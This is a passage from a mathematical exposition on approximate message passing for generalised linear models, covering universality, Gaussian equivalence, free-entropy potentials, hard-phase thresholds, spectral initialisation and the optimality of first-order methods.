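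The proof replaces each jump with a steep ramp, applies the ordinary theorem to the ramped denoiser, and bounds the difference between the two runs. The runs differ substantially only in coordinates whose readings lie close to a jump, and few do because the density of the readings is bounded. The result requires a Gaussian matrix, some label noise, a fixed number of steps and denoisers chosen in advance.

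In simulations, the weights took eight equally spaced values, with $\alpha=2$ and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. The denoiser rounded each reading to the nearest allowed value. State evolution predicted a squared error of 0.0249 after 12 steps. With the boundary term, the average error differed from this prediction by 0.010 for 64 weights and by 0.00004 for 8,192, a decrease roughly proportional to $1/d$. With the standard coefficient, the error exceeded 1 from the sixth step on, which is worse than estimating every weight as zero.

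A few runs can fail without this being visible in the average. At 24 decibels, using coefficients computed in advance, 7 of 400 runs with 1,024 weights left the predicted path and did not recover, while none of 200 runs with 4,096 weights did so. The theorem also does not cover thresholds that the algorithm sets from its own noise estimate, which are common in practice.

### Matrices with other entries

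*Universality* is the finding that the large-$d$ behaviour of an algorithm depends on only a few features of the random matrix. For AMP on a matrix with independent entries, those features are the mean and variance of the entries, so a matrix of random signs scaled to variance $1/d$ gives the same state evolution as a Gaussian one.

The two-step expansion that produced the Onsager term suggests why. Its correction involves $\sum_jA_{ij}^2f'$, which approaches a value that depends on the entries only through their variance. Third powers of the entries have size $d^{-3/2}$, so a sum of $d$ of them is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. A proof can replace the entries with Gaussian ones a few at a time. The first two moments match, so each replacement changes an average over coordinates only by terms starting at third order, roughly $d^{-5/2}$. With about $d^2$ entries, the total change is of order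 $1/\sqrt d$.

*Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition* (Dwivedi and Kim, 2026) traces how the assumptions for universality have weakened. Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari treated polynomial denoisers and symmetric matrices, and Chen and Lam treated smooth denoisers. Both results require entries with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Wang, Zhong and Fan allowed the variance to differ from entry to entry but imposed conditions on moments of every order. When all entries come from one distribution, Dwivedi and Kim require only that their fourth moment be finite before scaling by $1/\sqrt d$.

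If the data entries have a finite fourth moment, the largest of $d^2$ entries grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, so it vanishes after scaling by $1/\sqrt d$. With heavier tails, one entry can stay large after scaling and make one label depend strongly on one weight.

Dwivedi and Kim also show why this work could not reuse the conditioning proof, which needs the unused part of the matrix to be independent of the used part. They prove that, among matrices with independent entries of mean zero and equal variance, this independence holds for every choice of directions only if the entries are Gaussian. An earlier proof for non-Gaussian entries had assumed this independence. Dwivedi and Kim also give an example in which the usual state evolution fails when the variances average to the right value but differ across the matrix.

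The matrix entries need not be independent either. Dudeja, Lu and Sen (2022), in *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices*, study a version of AMP without memory terms that works on rotationally invariant matrices. They prove that it behaves the same way on a much broader class of matrices, some with very little randomness, such as a fixed matrix of sines with random signs. Their numerical experiments suggest that generic eigenvectors are enough for this, which helps explain why VAMP matched its theory on the genomics matrices.

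### Gaussian equivalence and real data

Images satisfy none of these conditions. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and so are the features that a neural network extracts from them. Theorists predict learning curves on such data using a further form of universality called *Gaussian equivalence*.

A weighted sum of features in a generalised linear model is approximately Gaussian if it has many small terms that are not too dependent. Its distribution then depends only on the mean and covariance of the features. To predict the learning curve for images, one can therefore estimate their mean and covariance from a large pool, replace the images with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean and covariance, and compute the learning curve for the Gaussian problem.

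On non-Gaussian data, the central limit step can fail, so the weighted sum for a new input may not be Gaussian. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that with squared loss, the error can still be the same as for Gaussian data when this happens.

Gaussian equivalence can predict the squared error correctly but the classification error wrongly. Suppose each input contains one strong two-valued factor $f=\pm1$ that is also its label, and the learner's weighted sum is $z=\sqrt{0.8}\,f+\sqrt{0.2}\,\xi$, with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian, so the distribution of $z$ has two peaks. Gaussian equivalence replaces $f$ with a Gaussian variable that has the same correlation with $z$, and takes its sign as the label. The best linear prediction of $f$ from $z$ has squared error 0.2 in both cases, but the sign of $z$ mislabels 2.3%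 of the real inputs, while Gaussian equivalence predicts 14.8%.

Describing each of the two groups by its own Gaussian fixes the problem in this example. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) reviews results that justify this description when weighted sums of the data behave as Gaussian within each group. The paper itself studies mixtures built from a few linear factors, for which the equivalence between the data and their Gaussian description can fail in classification.

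The equivalence can also fail when every feature has a small weight. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random features in the quadratic regime, where the number of samples grows like $d^2$ instead of $d$. For example, if each product $x_ix_j$ of Gaussian inputs has weight $u_iu_j$, where $u$ is a unit vector spread over many coordinates, then all $d^2$ weights are tiny. But the weighted sum equals $(x\cdot u)^2$, which is never negative, while a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance would be negative 24% of the time.

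## Fixed points, the best possible overlap and the hard phase

State evolution predicts the overlap that AMP reaches, but a slower method might reach a higher overlap on the same data. For generalised linear models in the Bayes-optimal setting, one function of two variables gives both AMP's overlap and the best overlap that any method can reach. AMP's overlap is at a stationary point of this function, and the best overlap is at its highest point.

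### The free entropy and its potential

The normalising constant $Z$ of the posterior is the probability of the observed labels given the inputs, averaged over the prior on the weights. The *free entropy* is its logarithm per weight, $\frac1d\log Z$. With noiseless sign labels and weights of $\pm1$, $Z$ is the fraction of the $2^d$ weight vectors that fit every label, so adding $\log 2$ to the free entropy gives the logarithm of the number of vectors that fit, divided by $d$.

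Barbier and colleagues prove that in the proportional limit the free entropy converges to

$$\max_{0\le q\le\rho}\;\min_{r\ge0}\; f(q,r),\qquad f(q,r)=\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}{2}.$$

Physicists had derived this formula decades earlier for particular cases, with the replica method. The function $f$ is the *potential*, and its first two terms each describe a problem with a single unknown number:

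$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}\log\int P_0(w)\,e^{rRw-rw^2/2}\,dw,\qquad \Psi(q)=\mathbb{E}\log\mathcal Z(y;\omega,\rho-q).$$

In $\psi$, $R=W+\xi/\sqrt r$ is the reading from the scalar Gaussian channel, with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian, so this term depends only on the prior. In $\Psi$, the learner knows a part $\omega$ of the weighted sum $z$, where $\omega$ has variance $q$, and $\mathcal Z$ is the probability of the label given $\omega$, so this term depends only on the output rule.

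### Why the stationary points are fixed points

Differentiating $\psi$ directly gives

$$\psi'(r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[W\eta+\frac{\xi\,\eta}{2\sqrt r}-\frac12\langle w^2\rangle\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the posterior mean of the weight and $\langle w^2\rangle$ its posterior mean square. Stein's lemma replaces $\mathbb{E}[\xi\eta]$ with $\sqrt r\,\mathbb{E}[\langle w^2\rangle-\eta^2]$, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[W\eta]-\frac12\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$. The Nishimori identity makes these two expectations equal, so $\psi'(r)=\frac12\mathbb{E}[W\eta]$.

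For $\Psi$, the useful fact is that $\mathcal Z$ is a Gaussian average over $z$ and therefore satisfies the heat equation $\partial_V\mathcal Z=\frac12\partial_\omega^2\mathcal Z$. Raising $q$ increases the variance of $\omega$ and reduces the remaining variance $V=\rho-q$ by the same amount. Hence

$$\Psi'(q)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\int\Big[\tfrac12\partial_\omega^2(\mathcal Z\log\mathcal Z)-\partial_V(\mathcal Z\log\mathcal Z)\Big]dy=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\int\mathcal Z\,(\partial_\omega\log\mathcal Z)^2\,dy.$$

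Every term containing a second derivative of $\mathcal Z$ cancels. Since $\partial_\omega\log\mathcal Z$ is the output function, the result is $\frac12\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]$. The derivatives of the potential are therefore

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial r}=\frac12\big(\mathbb{E}[W\eta]-q\big),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}=\frac12\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]-r\big).$$

Setting both to zero gives $q=\mathbb{E}[W\eta]$ and $r=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]$, which are the two equations of Bayes-optimal state evolution at a fixed point.

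The potential also shows which way state evolution moves. Let $\varphi(q)=\min_r f(q,r)$, and let $r^*(q)$ be the signal strength at which the scalar channel has overlap $q$. Then $\varphi'(q)=\frac12(\alpha\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]-r^*(q))$. If this slope is positive, the labels supply a stronger signal than the current overlap requires, and the next overlap is larger. AMP thus moves uphill on $\varphi$. Because both state evolution equations are increasing functions, an overlap below a fixed point stays below it at every later step. Starting from no knowledge of the weights, AMP therefore stops at the first stable fixed point it reaches. *Degree-$o(n)$ optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a different model, but uses the opposite sign convention, so state evolution moves downhill there.

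### The best possible overlap

Barbier and colleagues prove that the overlap between $w^*$ and a random sample from the posterior converges, up to sign, to the value $q^*$ that maximises $\varphi$. This holds for every $\alpha$ except a countable set where two maxima tie. Unless symmetry makes the sign of $w^*$ impossible to recover, the smallest possible squared error is $\rho-q^*$, and AMP reaches it if and only if its overlap converges to $q^*$.

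Their proof connects the real problem to the two scalar ones by a continuous path. Along the path, the original labels become less informative, while direct noisy readings of each weight, and of each label's weighted sum, become more informative. The free entropy changes by an explicit term plus a remainder proportional to the difference between the overlap and a function $q(t)$ that can be chosen freely. Setting $q(t)$ equal to the average overlap makes the remainder vanish, provided that the overlap does not fluctuate. The Nishimori identity guarantees that it does not, once the learner also receives a tiny amount of extra information about the weights. The proof requires the Bayes-optimal setting, but the entries of $X$ need not be Gaussian, only independent with mean zero, equal variance and bounded third moments.

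The *hard phase* is the range of $\alpha$ in which $q^*$ exceeds the overlap that AMP reaches. It arises when $\varphi$ has two maxima and the one at the larger overlap is higher. The best overlap jumps at $\alpha_{\rm IT}$ (IT for "information-theoretic"), where the two maxima are equally high. AMP remains at the maximum with the lower overlap until that maximum disappears, at a larger value $\alpha_{\rm AMP}$. Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová (2022), in *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness*, similarly distinguish whether the data determine the hidden vector from whether an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats AMP in the hard phase.

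*Mutual Information and Optimality of Approximate Message-Passing in Random Linear Estimation* (Barbier, Macris and colleagues, 2017) had already proved that AMP is optimal outside the hard phase for linear outputs and discrete priors. It also showed that the hard phase vanishes if the data matrix has the spatially coupled design mentioned earlier. Avoiding the hard phase this way requires choosing the measurements, which a learner who receives data with independent entries cannot do.

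### Sign outputs: a gap for binary weights, none for Gaussian ones

When the labels are noiseless signs and the weights are $\pm1$, perfect recovery ($q=1$) is always a fixed point. Its potential $\varphi$ is $-\log2$ for every $\alpha$, because the teacher's vector makes up a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the prior. When labels are few, $\varphi$ has a higher maximum at a lower overlap, which corresponds to the many other vectors that also fit the data. Each new label eliminates some of these vectors and lowers this maximum. At $\alpha_{\rm IT}\approx1.249$ the maximum drops to $-\log2$, and beyond that only the teacher's weights fit every label.

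At this value of $\alpha$, the fixed-point equations give an overlap of about 0.70 at the lower maximum, which corresponds to a classification error of about 19%. The best possible error therefore drops abruptly from about 19% to zero. AMP remains at the lower maximum until $\alpha_{\rm AMP}\approx1.493$. Just below that threshold, it still mislabels about one new input in ten, although the labels completely determine the weights.

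Géza Györgyi computed both numbers in 1990 but, according to Barbier and colleagues, attached no algorithmic meaning to the larger one. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung argued in the same year that misleading states persist up to at least $\alpha\approx1.628$, and there was speculation that sampling algorithms would fail below that value. State evolution shows that AMP succeeds at a smaller $\alpha$. For comparison, Barbier and colleagues ran logistic regression with a tuned penalty, which did not reach perfect prediction near AMP's threshold.

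Gaussian weights behave differently. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, $r^*(q)=q/(1-q)$, so an overlap $q$ is a fixed point at exactly one value of $\alpha$:

$$\alpha(q)=\frac{q}{(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]}.$$

For sign outputs, the earlier formula for $\mathbb{E}[g_{\rm out}^2]$ turns this into

$$\alpha(q)=q\Big/\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\Phi(-u)}\right],\qquad u=\xi\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

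The fraction in the expectation shrinks as $u$ moves away from zero, and a larger $q$ spreads $u$ out. The denominator therefore falls as $q$ rises, so $\alpha(q)$ increases steadily and each $\alpha$ has a single fixed point. This means that AMP is optimal and there is no hard phase. The overlap of 0.486 that AMP reached at $\alpha=1$ in the earlier worked example is therefore the best any method can achieve.

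Barbier and colleagues also find no gap between AMP's error and the best possible error for *Gauss-Bernoulli* weights, which are zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. With 20% of the weights nonzero, the best possible error declines smoothly as $\alpha$ grows, and AMP matches it at every $\alpha$. Logistic regression with a penalty that favours sparse weights comes close. Perfect recovery is not a competing fixed point here, because a finite number of binary labels per weight cannot determine a real number exactly.

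### When zero overlap is a trap

An output rule is *even* if $z$ and $-z$ give the same distribution of labels. For any even rule and a prior with mean zero, GAMP started at $w^0=0$ stays there, as it does with absolute-value labels. At $\omega=0$, any label is equally compatible with $z$ and $-z$, so $g_{\rm out}$ and the signal strength are zero, and the next estimate is the prior mean, which is zero. Zero overlap is therefore a fixed point for every $\alpha$.

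Whether AMP can leave it depends on what happens to a tiny overlap. Two approximations are enough to find out.

For small $r$, the denoiser is nearly linear, $\eta(R)\approx\rho rR$, so the next overlap is

$$q_{t+1}\approx\rho^2r_t.$$

For small $q$, $g_{\rm out}\approx\omega\,\partial_\omega g_{\rm out}$, with the slope evaluated at $\omega=0$ and $V=\rho$. The formula for this slope in the section on GAMP gives $(\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]-\rho)/\rho^2$, because the mean of $z$ given $y$ is zero. Since $\omega$ has variance $q_t$,

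$$r_t\approx\frac{\alpha q_t}{\rho^2}\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]}{\rho}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

Combining the two approximations shows that each step multiplies the overlap by $\alpha$ times the last expectation. The overlap grows if this factor exceeds 1, so the weak-recovery threshold is

$$\alpha_c=1\Big/\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]}{\rho}-1\Big)^2\right].$$

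The expectation measures how much a label reveals about the size of $z$. The threshold depends on the prior only through its variance, so knowing that the weights are sparse or binary does not help AMP get started. For $y=|z|$ and $\rho=1$, we have $\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]=z^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[(z^2-1)^2]=2$, so $\alpha_c=1/2$. No even rule can have a lower threshold, because the conditional mean of $z^2$ cannot have a larger variance than $z^2$.

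### Absolute-value outputs

With dense Gaussian weights and noiseless labels $y=|z|$, the formula for $\alpha(q)$ above still applies, but the curve is no longer increasing. It starts at $1/2$ when $q$ is near zero, rises to about 1.128 at an overlap of roughly 0.85, and falls back to 1 as $q$ approaches 1. This shape determines how the problem behaves at every $\alpha$:

- Below $1/2$, zero is the best possible overlap, and no method does better than guessing.
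- Between $1/2$ and 1, AMP reaches a partial overlap, which is the best possible.
- Between 1 and 1.128, perfect recovery is possible, but AMP stops at the partial overlap. This is the hard phase.
- Above 1.128, AMP recovers the weights.

The lower end of the hard phase follows from the potential near perfect recovery. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the weights are standard Gaussians and the rest are zero, and let $V=\rho-q$ be the small remaining error. Each label then pins $z$ down to within about $\sqrt V$, which adds $\frac12\log(1/V)$ to the log-probability density of the label. Specifying the nonzero weights to the matching precision costs $\frac\rho2\log(1/V)$ per weight. The potential therefore grows like

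$$\frac{\alpha-\rho}{2}\log\frac1V,$$

which goes to $+\infty$ when $\alpha>\rho$ and to $-\infty$ when $\alpha<\rho$. Recovery becomes possible at $\alpha_{\rm IT}=\rho$, the same threshold as for linear outputs. (The divergence is why the theorem requires either discrete labels or a little noise. The noise can be arbitrarily small.) Barbier and colleagues give another way to see that losing the signs costs nothing in principle: one could try all $2^n$ sign patterns and solve a linear problem for each, and only the correct pattern should yield a sparse solution.

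AMP needs more labels when the outputs lose their signs. With linear outputs, $\alpha_{\rm AMP}$ goes to zero as the weights become sparser, but with absolute values it cannot drop below $\alpha_c=1/2$. If 1% of the weights are nonzero, recovery is possible in principle from $\alpha=0.01$, yet AMP does no better than guessing until $\alpha=0.5$. If half the weights are nonzero, recovery is possible in principle from $\alpha=0.5$, and $\alpha_{\rm AMP}$ is about 0.90. PhaseMax, a convex method for phase retrieval, needed about four times the theoretical minimum number of labels in that case.

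The same count gives the threshold for rectified linear outputs, $y=\max(0,z)$. Only the positive labels, which are half of the total, determine $z$ exactly, so recovery requires $\alpha>2\rho$. The zero labels don't lower this threshold, but they reduce the number of samples AMP needs. When 20% of the weights are nonzero, the threshold is $\alpha=0.4$ and AMP succeeds from $\alpha=0.589$. Two convex methods that Barbier and colleagues tried needed $\alpha$ of about 1.

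### The symmetric door

The *symmetric door* rule gives the label $+1$ if $|z|$ exceeds a constant $K$ and $-1$ otherwise. Let the weights be $\pm1$, and choose $K=0.6745$ so that the two labels are equally common. At zero overlap, each label has probability one half, so the potential is $-\alpha\log2$. At perfect recovery it is $-\log2$, as for the perceptron. These two values are equal at $\alpha=1$. Barbier and colleagues found numerically that no intermediate overlap gives a higher potential, so the best possible overlap jumps from zero to one at $\alpha=1$. Perfect recovery is impossible at smaller $\alpha$, because each weight contains one bit and each label provides at most one bit.

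For this rule, $\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]$ is 1.857 for one label and 0.143 for the other, so the expectation in the formula for $\alpha_c$ is $0.857^2\approx0.735$, and $\alpha_c\approx1.36$. AMP's overlap is zero below $\alpha_c$, partial from there to $\alpha_{\rm AMP}\approx1.566$, and perfect above that. The hard phase runs from $\alpha=1$ to $1.566$. Barbier and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on these labels, and it learned the rule only approximately, even with far more data than AMP needs.

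The thresholds for noiseless labels are as follows. Barbier and colleagues computed most of them numerically, without rigorous bounds on the numerical error.

| Output rule | Weights | AMP leaves zero overlap | Perfect recovery possible | AMP recovers perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | $\pm1$ | 0 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Sign | Gaussian or Gauss-Bernoulli | 0 | never | never |
| Absolute value | Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
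| Absolute value | half zero, half Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Rectified linear | 80% zero, 20% Gaussian | 0 | 0.4 | 0.589 |
| Symmetric door, $K=0.6745$ | $\pm1$ | 1.36 | 1 | 1.566 |

These values assume a data matrix with independent entries. *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* (Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) derives the weak-recovery and full-recovery thresholds for absolute-value outputs with many other random matrices, in terms of their singular values.

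### Starting from an eigenvector

Above $\alpha_c$ a small overlap grows. The *spectral initialisation* mentioned earlier supplies one, from the leading eigenvector of

$$M=X^\top\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathcal T(y_1),\dots,\mathcal T(y_n)\big)X,$$

where $\mathcal T$ is a function of the label. Without the weights $\mathcal T(y_\mu)$, the inputs have the same variance in every direction. With them, and with $\rho=1$, the average of $M$ is

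$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)]\,I+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal T(y)(z^2-1)\big]\frac{w^*w^{*\top}}{d}\right).$$

If $\mathcal T$ tends to be large when $z^2$ is large, $M$ tends to be larger along $w^*$ than in other directions. With enough samples, this difference exceeds the random spread of the other eigenvalues, and the leading eigenvector of $M$ points partly along $w^*$ or $-w^*$.

AMP itself suggests a good choice of $\mathcal T$. Near zero overlap and with $\rho=1$, each correction is $g_\mu=G_\mu\omega_\mu$, where $G_\mu=\mathbb{E}[z^2|y_\mu]-1$. Exactly at the threshold the iterates neither grow nor shrink, so the line $\omega=Xw-g$ gives $\omega_\mu=(Xw)_\mu/(1+G_\mu)$. One step of AMP then multiplies $w$ by $M$ with

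$$\mathcal T(y)=\frac{G}{1+G}=1-\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[z^2|y]}.$$

For absolute-value outputs this is $1-1/y^2$. Early AMP steps thus resemble the power method, which finds a leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication.

Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, prove that the spectral method reaches the information-theoretic limit for phase retrieval with Gaussian inputs, since no estimator has a nonzero overlap with the signal below the method's threshold. This result concerns signals without special structure. For sparse weights, or for binary weights with the symmetric door activation, recovery can be possible where the spectral method fails. For a large class of generalised linear models, Mondelli and Montanari also prove that zero is a stable fixed point of AMP whenever the spectral method fails, so AMP gets stuck there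 too.

The proof of state evolution requires a starting point independent of $X$, but the eigenvector depends on $X$. Mondelli and Venkataramanan (2020), in *Approximate Message Passing with Spectral Initialization for Generalized Linear Models*, solve this with an artificial algorithm that exists only in the proof. It starts from a vector that has some overlap with $w^*$ but is independent of $X$. Its first phase is an AMP iteration with linear functions, which converges towards the leading eigenvector of $M$, and its second phase is the actual AMP for the problem. The standard theorem covers both phases because together they form a single AMP iteration with a valid start. The proof then shows that the real algorithm, started from the eigenvector, stays close to the second phase. State evolution for the real algorithm therefore has its usual form, with the overlap of the eigenvector as its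 initial value.

### Overlap between two solutions

AMP also runs on problems without a teacher, where the number it tracks has a different meaning. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, from July 2026, applies AMP to perceptrons with weights of $\pm1$. The learner gives each weight vector a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta k}$, where $k$ is the number of training labels the vector gets wrong and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At $\beta=\infty$, only vectors that fit every label remain.

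AMP returns an estimate $a_i$ of the mean of each weight under this distribution. If $w$ and $w'$ are two independent samples, the average of $w_iw'_i$ is $a_i^2$. The overlap between the samples is therefore

$$\frac{w\cdot w'}{d}\approx\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d a_i^2,$$

which is the self-overlap $q$ of AMP's estimate. The paper tested this on random labels, with 1,000 weights and 20 data sets for each setting, at $\beta=3$, 6 and $\infty$. AMP's values agreed with the replica prediction over a range of $\alpha$.

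No rule generates random labels, so there is no $w^*$ and no $m$. The overlap between samples measures how tightly the data restrict the weights, and it can be large even though no weight vector predicts new labels better than chance.

When a teacher generates the labels, we can define both the overlap between a sampled solution and the teacher and the overlap between two sampled solutions. At $\beta=\infty$ the learner's distribution is the true posterior, and the Nishimori identity makes the two overlaps equal. At finite $\beta$ the learner's distribution allows for labelling errors that the teacher never makes, so the overlaps generally differ. The error of a single sampled solution then depends only on its overlap with the teacher, while the error of the averaged estimate depends on both overlaps.

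In the hard phase, AMP gives the wrong overlap between two solutions even at $\beta=\infty$. At $\alpha=1.3$ only the teacher's vector fits every label, so any two samples coincide and their overlap is 1. When AMP starts without knowledge of the weights, its estimate of this overlap converges to about 0.73.

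## Whether any efficient algorithm does better

In the hard phase, AMP estimates the weights less accurately than the data allow. The leading conjecture is that every other efficient algorithm also falls short. Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020) give a careful statement of it in *The estimation error of general first order methods*: no algorithm with running time polynomial in $d$ beats Bayes-optimal AMP, provided AMP also receives an arbitrarily weak hint about $w^*$ so that it can leave zero overlap.

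Nobody has proved that approximate message passing does at least as well as every other efficient algorithm. Standard assumptions such as P $\neq$ NP concern the hardest possible inputs, and Montanari and Wein (2022) point out in *Equivalence of Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials in Rank-One Matrix Estimation* that these assumptions are ill-suited to problems with random inputs. Existing proofs cover two restricted classes of algorithm: first-order methods and, for one model, low-degree polynomials.

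### First-order methods

A *first-order method* touches the data only through multiplications by $X$ and $X^\top$. Celentano and colleagues let such a method keep every vector it has computed so far. It starts from $h^1=X^\top F_0(y)$ and then repeats

$$u^t = XG_t(h^1,\dots,h^t)+\tilde G_t(u^1,\dots,u^{t-1};y),$$

$$h^{t+1} = X^\top F_t(u^1,\dots,u^t;y)+\tilde F_t(h^1,\dots,h^t).$$

The functions act on each coordinate separately, are Lipschitz, and do not depend on $X$. The estimate $\hat w^t$ is any such function of $h^1,\dots,h^t$. For a Gaussian data matrix and any generalised linear model whose labels grow at most linearly with $z$, the theorem is

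$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac{|\hat w^t-w^*|^2}{d}\;\ge\;\rho-q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the overlap that Bayes-optimal state evolution predicts after $t$ steps. Bayes-optimal AMP attains the bound.

Gradient descent belongs to this class because the gradient of a loss $\sum_\mu\ell(y_\mu,(Xw)_\mu)$ is $X^\top\ell'(y,Xw)$. Each step multiplies by $X$, applies a function to each coordinate, multiplies by $X^\top$ and adds the result to the old estimate. Momentum adds earlier iterates, and a penalty that acts on each weight separately adds one more coordinatewise function. All of this holds even if the loss is not convex.

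The linear regression example with $\alpha=2$, $\Delta=0.2$ and Gaussian weights allows a direct check. The optimal denoiser is linear because the weights are Gaussian, so the best two-step method is the best combination of $X^\top y$ and $X^\top X X^\top y$. Its error, computed from the eigenvalue averages used earlier, is 0.223, the same as AMP's after two steps. Two steps of gradient descent also reach 0.223 if the two step sizes are tuned separately, but reach 0.239 at best with a single step size.

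The theorem also limits how well first-order methods can classify. These methods can rescale their estimates, so their normalised overlap is at most $\sqrt{q_t/\rho}$. Therefore, in the earlier example with sign labels and $\alpha=1$, no first-order method has a lower classification error than GAMP after the same number of steps.

In sparse phase retrieval, AMP needs far more samples than it takes to determine the weights. Celentano and colleagues apply the theorem here to a first-order method that starts with a hint whose normalised overlap with $w^*$ is $\sqrt a$. Below the weak-recovery threshold $\alpha_c$, and for smooth noisy versions of the output rule, the method can increase this overlap by at most a constant factor when $a$ is small.

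The theorem requires the number of steps to stay fixed as $d$ grows, so it doesn't cover the roughly $\log d$ steps that AMP needs to escape from a random start. It also doesn't cover methods that solve a whole optimisation problem or invert a matrix at each step, which is why VAMP's first step can beat AMP's.

### Reducing any first-order method to AMP

The reduction is easiest to follow in the uncorrected iteration $x^{t+1}=Af(x^t)$ with a symmetric Gaussian matrix. Let $z^1=x^1$. AMP's second iterate is $z^2=Af(x^1)-b_1f(x^0)$, so

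$$x^2=z^2+b_1f(x^0).$$

The uncorrected iterate $x^2$ is thus a known function of AMP's iterate $z^2$ and the starting point $x^0$. For the third step, we write $f(x^2)$ as a function of $z^2$ and $x^0$ and run AMP with memory, whose functions may depend on several past iterates. It multiplies $A$ by $f(x^2)$ and subtracts one correction for each earlier iterate. Adding the corrections back gives $x^3$, and later steps follow by induction.

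Every first-order method is therefore an AMP run with the same number of matrix multiplications, followed by coordinatewise arithmetic that does not use the data. State evolution applies to the AMP run, so finding the best first-order method reduces to finding the best functions for AMP with memory.

Celentano and colleagues solve that problem by moving to an infinite tree. They show that AMP has the same asymptotic error as message passing on the tree. Belief propagation is exact there, so no algorithm that uses only $t$ levels of the tree can beat it. Finally, they show that belief propagation on a tree with many branches behaves like Bayes-optimal AMP.

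### The spiked Wigner model and a second proof

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms*, avoid the tree. Their argument is simplest in the *spiked Wigner model*, which extends $\mathbb{Z}_2$ synchronisation from signs to weights with any known prior. The data are again a hidden rank-one signal plus the symmetric Gaussian matrix $A$:

$$Y=\frac{\lambda}{d}\,w^*w^{*\top}+A.$$

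The entries of $w^*$ are independent draws from the prior, which has mean square 1. AMP is still the symmetric iteration with $Y$ in place of $A$:

$$x^{t+1}=Yw^t-b_tw^{t-1},\qquad w^{t+1}=\eta_{t+1}(x^{t+1}),$$

with $b_t$ the average slope of $\eta_t$. Since $Yw^t=\lambda m_tw^*+Aw^t$, each $x^{t+1}$ behaves like $\lambda m_tw^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $q_t$. In the Bayes-optimal setting $m_t=q_t$, and dividing by $\lambda q_t$ gives the scalar channel with signal-to-noise ratio $r_t=\lambda^2q_t$. State evolution is therefore

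$$q_{t+1}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\eta(W+Z/\sqrt{r_t}\,;r_t)\big],\qquad r_t=\lambda^2q_t.$$

For a Gaussian prior the fixed point is $q=1-1/\lambda^2$ when $\lambda>1$. The leading eigenvector of $Y$ has the same squared normalised overlap with $w^*$, so AMP improves on the eigenvector only when the prior is not Gaussian.

Now take any AMP algorithm with memory. Montanari and Wu recombine the vectors that it multiplies by $Y$ into vectors $g_1,\dots,g_t$ that are orthogonal to one another and have $|g_s|^2=d$. The corrected products then behave like

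$$\lambda\frac{w^*\cdot g_s}{d}\,w^*+z^s,$$

where the noise vectors $z^s$ are independent and have variance 1. Independent noisy readings of the same weight combine into a single reading whose signal-to-noise ratio is the sum of theirs:

$$S_t=\lambda^2\sum_{s=1}^t\Big(\frac{w^*\cdot g_s}{d}\Big)^2.$$

The quality of the algorithm after $t$ multiplications depends only on $S_t$. Every $g_s$ in the sum is a function of the first $t-1$ products. Let $\hat w$ be the posterior mean of $w^*$ given those products. Then $w^*\cdot g_s/d$ and $\hat w\cdot g_s/d$ have the same limit. Because the $g_s$ are orthogonal, the squared overlaps of $\hat w$ with them sum to at most $|\hat w|^2/d$. Hence $S_t\le\lambda^2|\hat w|^2/d$, and the right-hand side grows with $S_{t-1}$. By induction, no algorithm has a larger $S_t$ than Bayes-optimal AMP, which feeds the posterior mean into the matrix at every step.

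The proof extends to generalised linear models, to matrices whose entries have a finite fourth moment before scaling, and, for Gaussian matrices, to non-separable functions. However, AMP is not always the best efficient algorithm when the noise is non-Gaussian. Suppose the weights are bounded and each noise entry is $\pm1/\sqrt d$. The signal in each entry of $Y$ is only of order $1/d$, so rounding the entry to the nearer of $\pm1/\sqrt d$ gives the noise exactly, and subtracting it leaves the signal. AMP applied to $Y$ does no better than it does with Gaussian noise. Montanari and Wu note more generally that applying a nonlinear function to each entry first can help when the noise is not Gaussian.

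They also compared algorithms on noiseless phase retrieval with 400 weights and either 600 or 1,000 samples, averaging over 50 trials. All started from the same eigenvector. AMP matched the theoretical bound over ten iterations, while gradient descent and two other first-order methods ended well below it, even with step sizes tuned by trial and error for gradient descent and one of the others. A prox-linear method, which solves a convex problem at every step and so lies outside the class, came close to the bound with 1,000 samples. It took 59 seconds on average, compared with 0.02 seconds for AMP.

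### Low-degree polynomials

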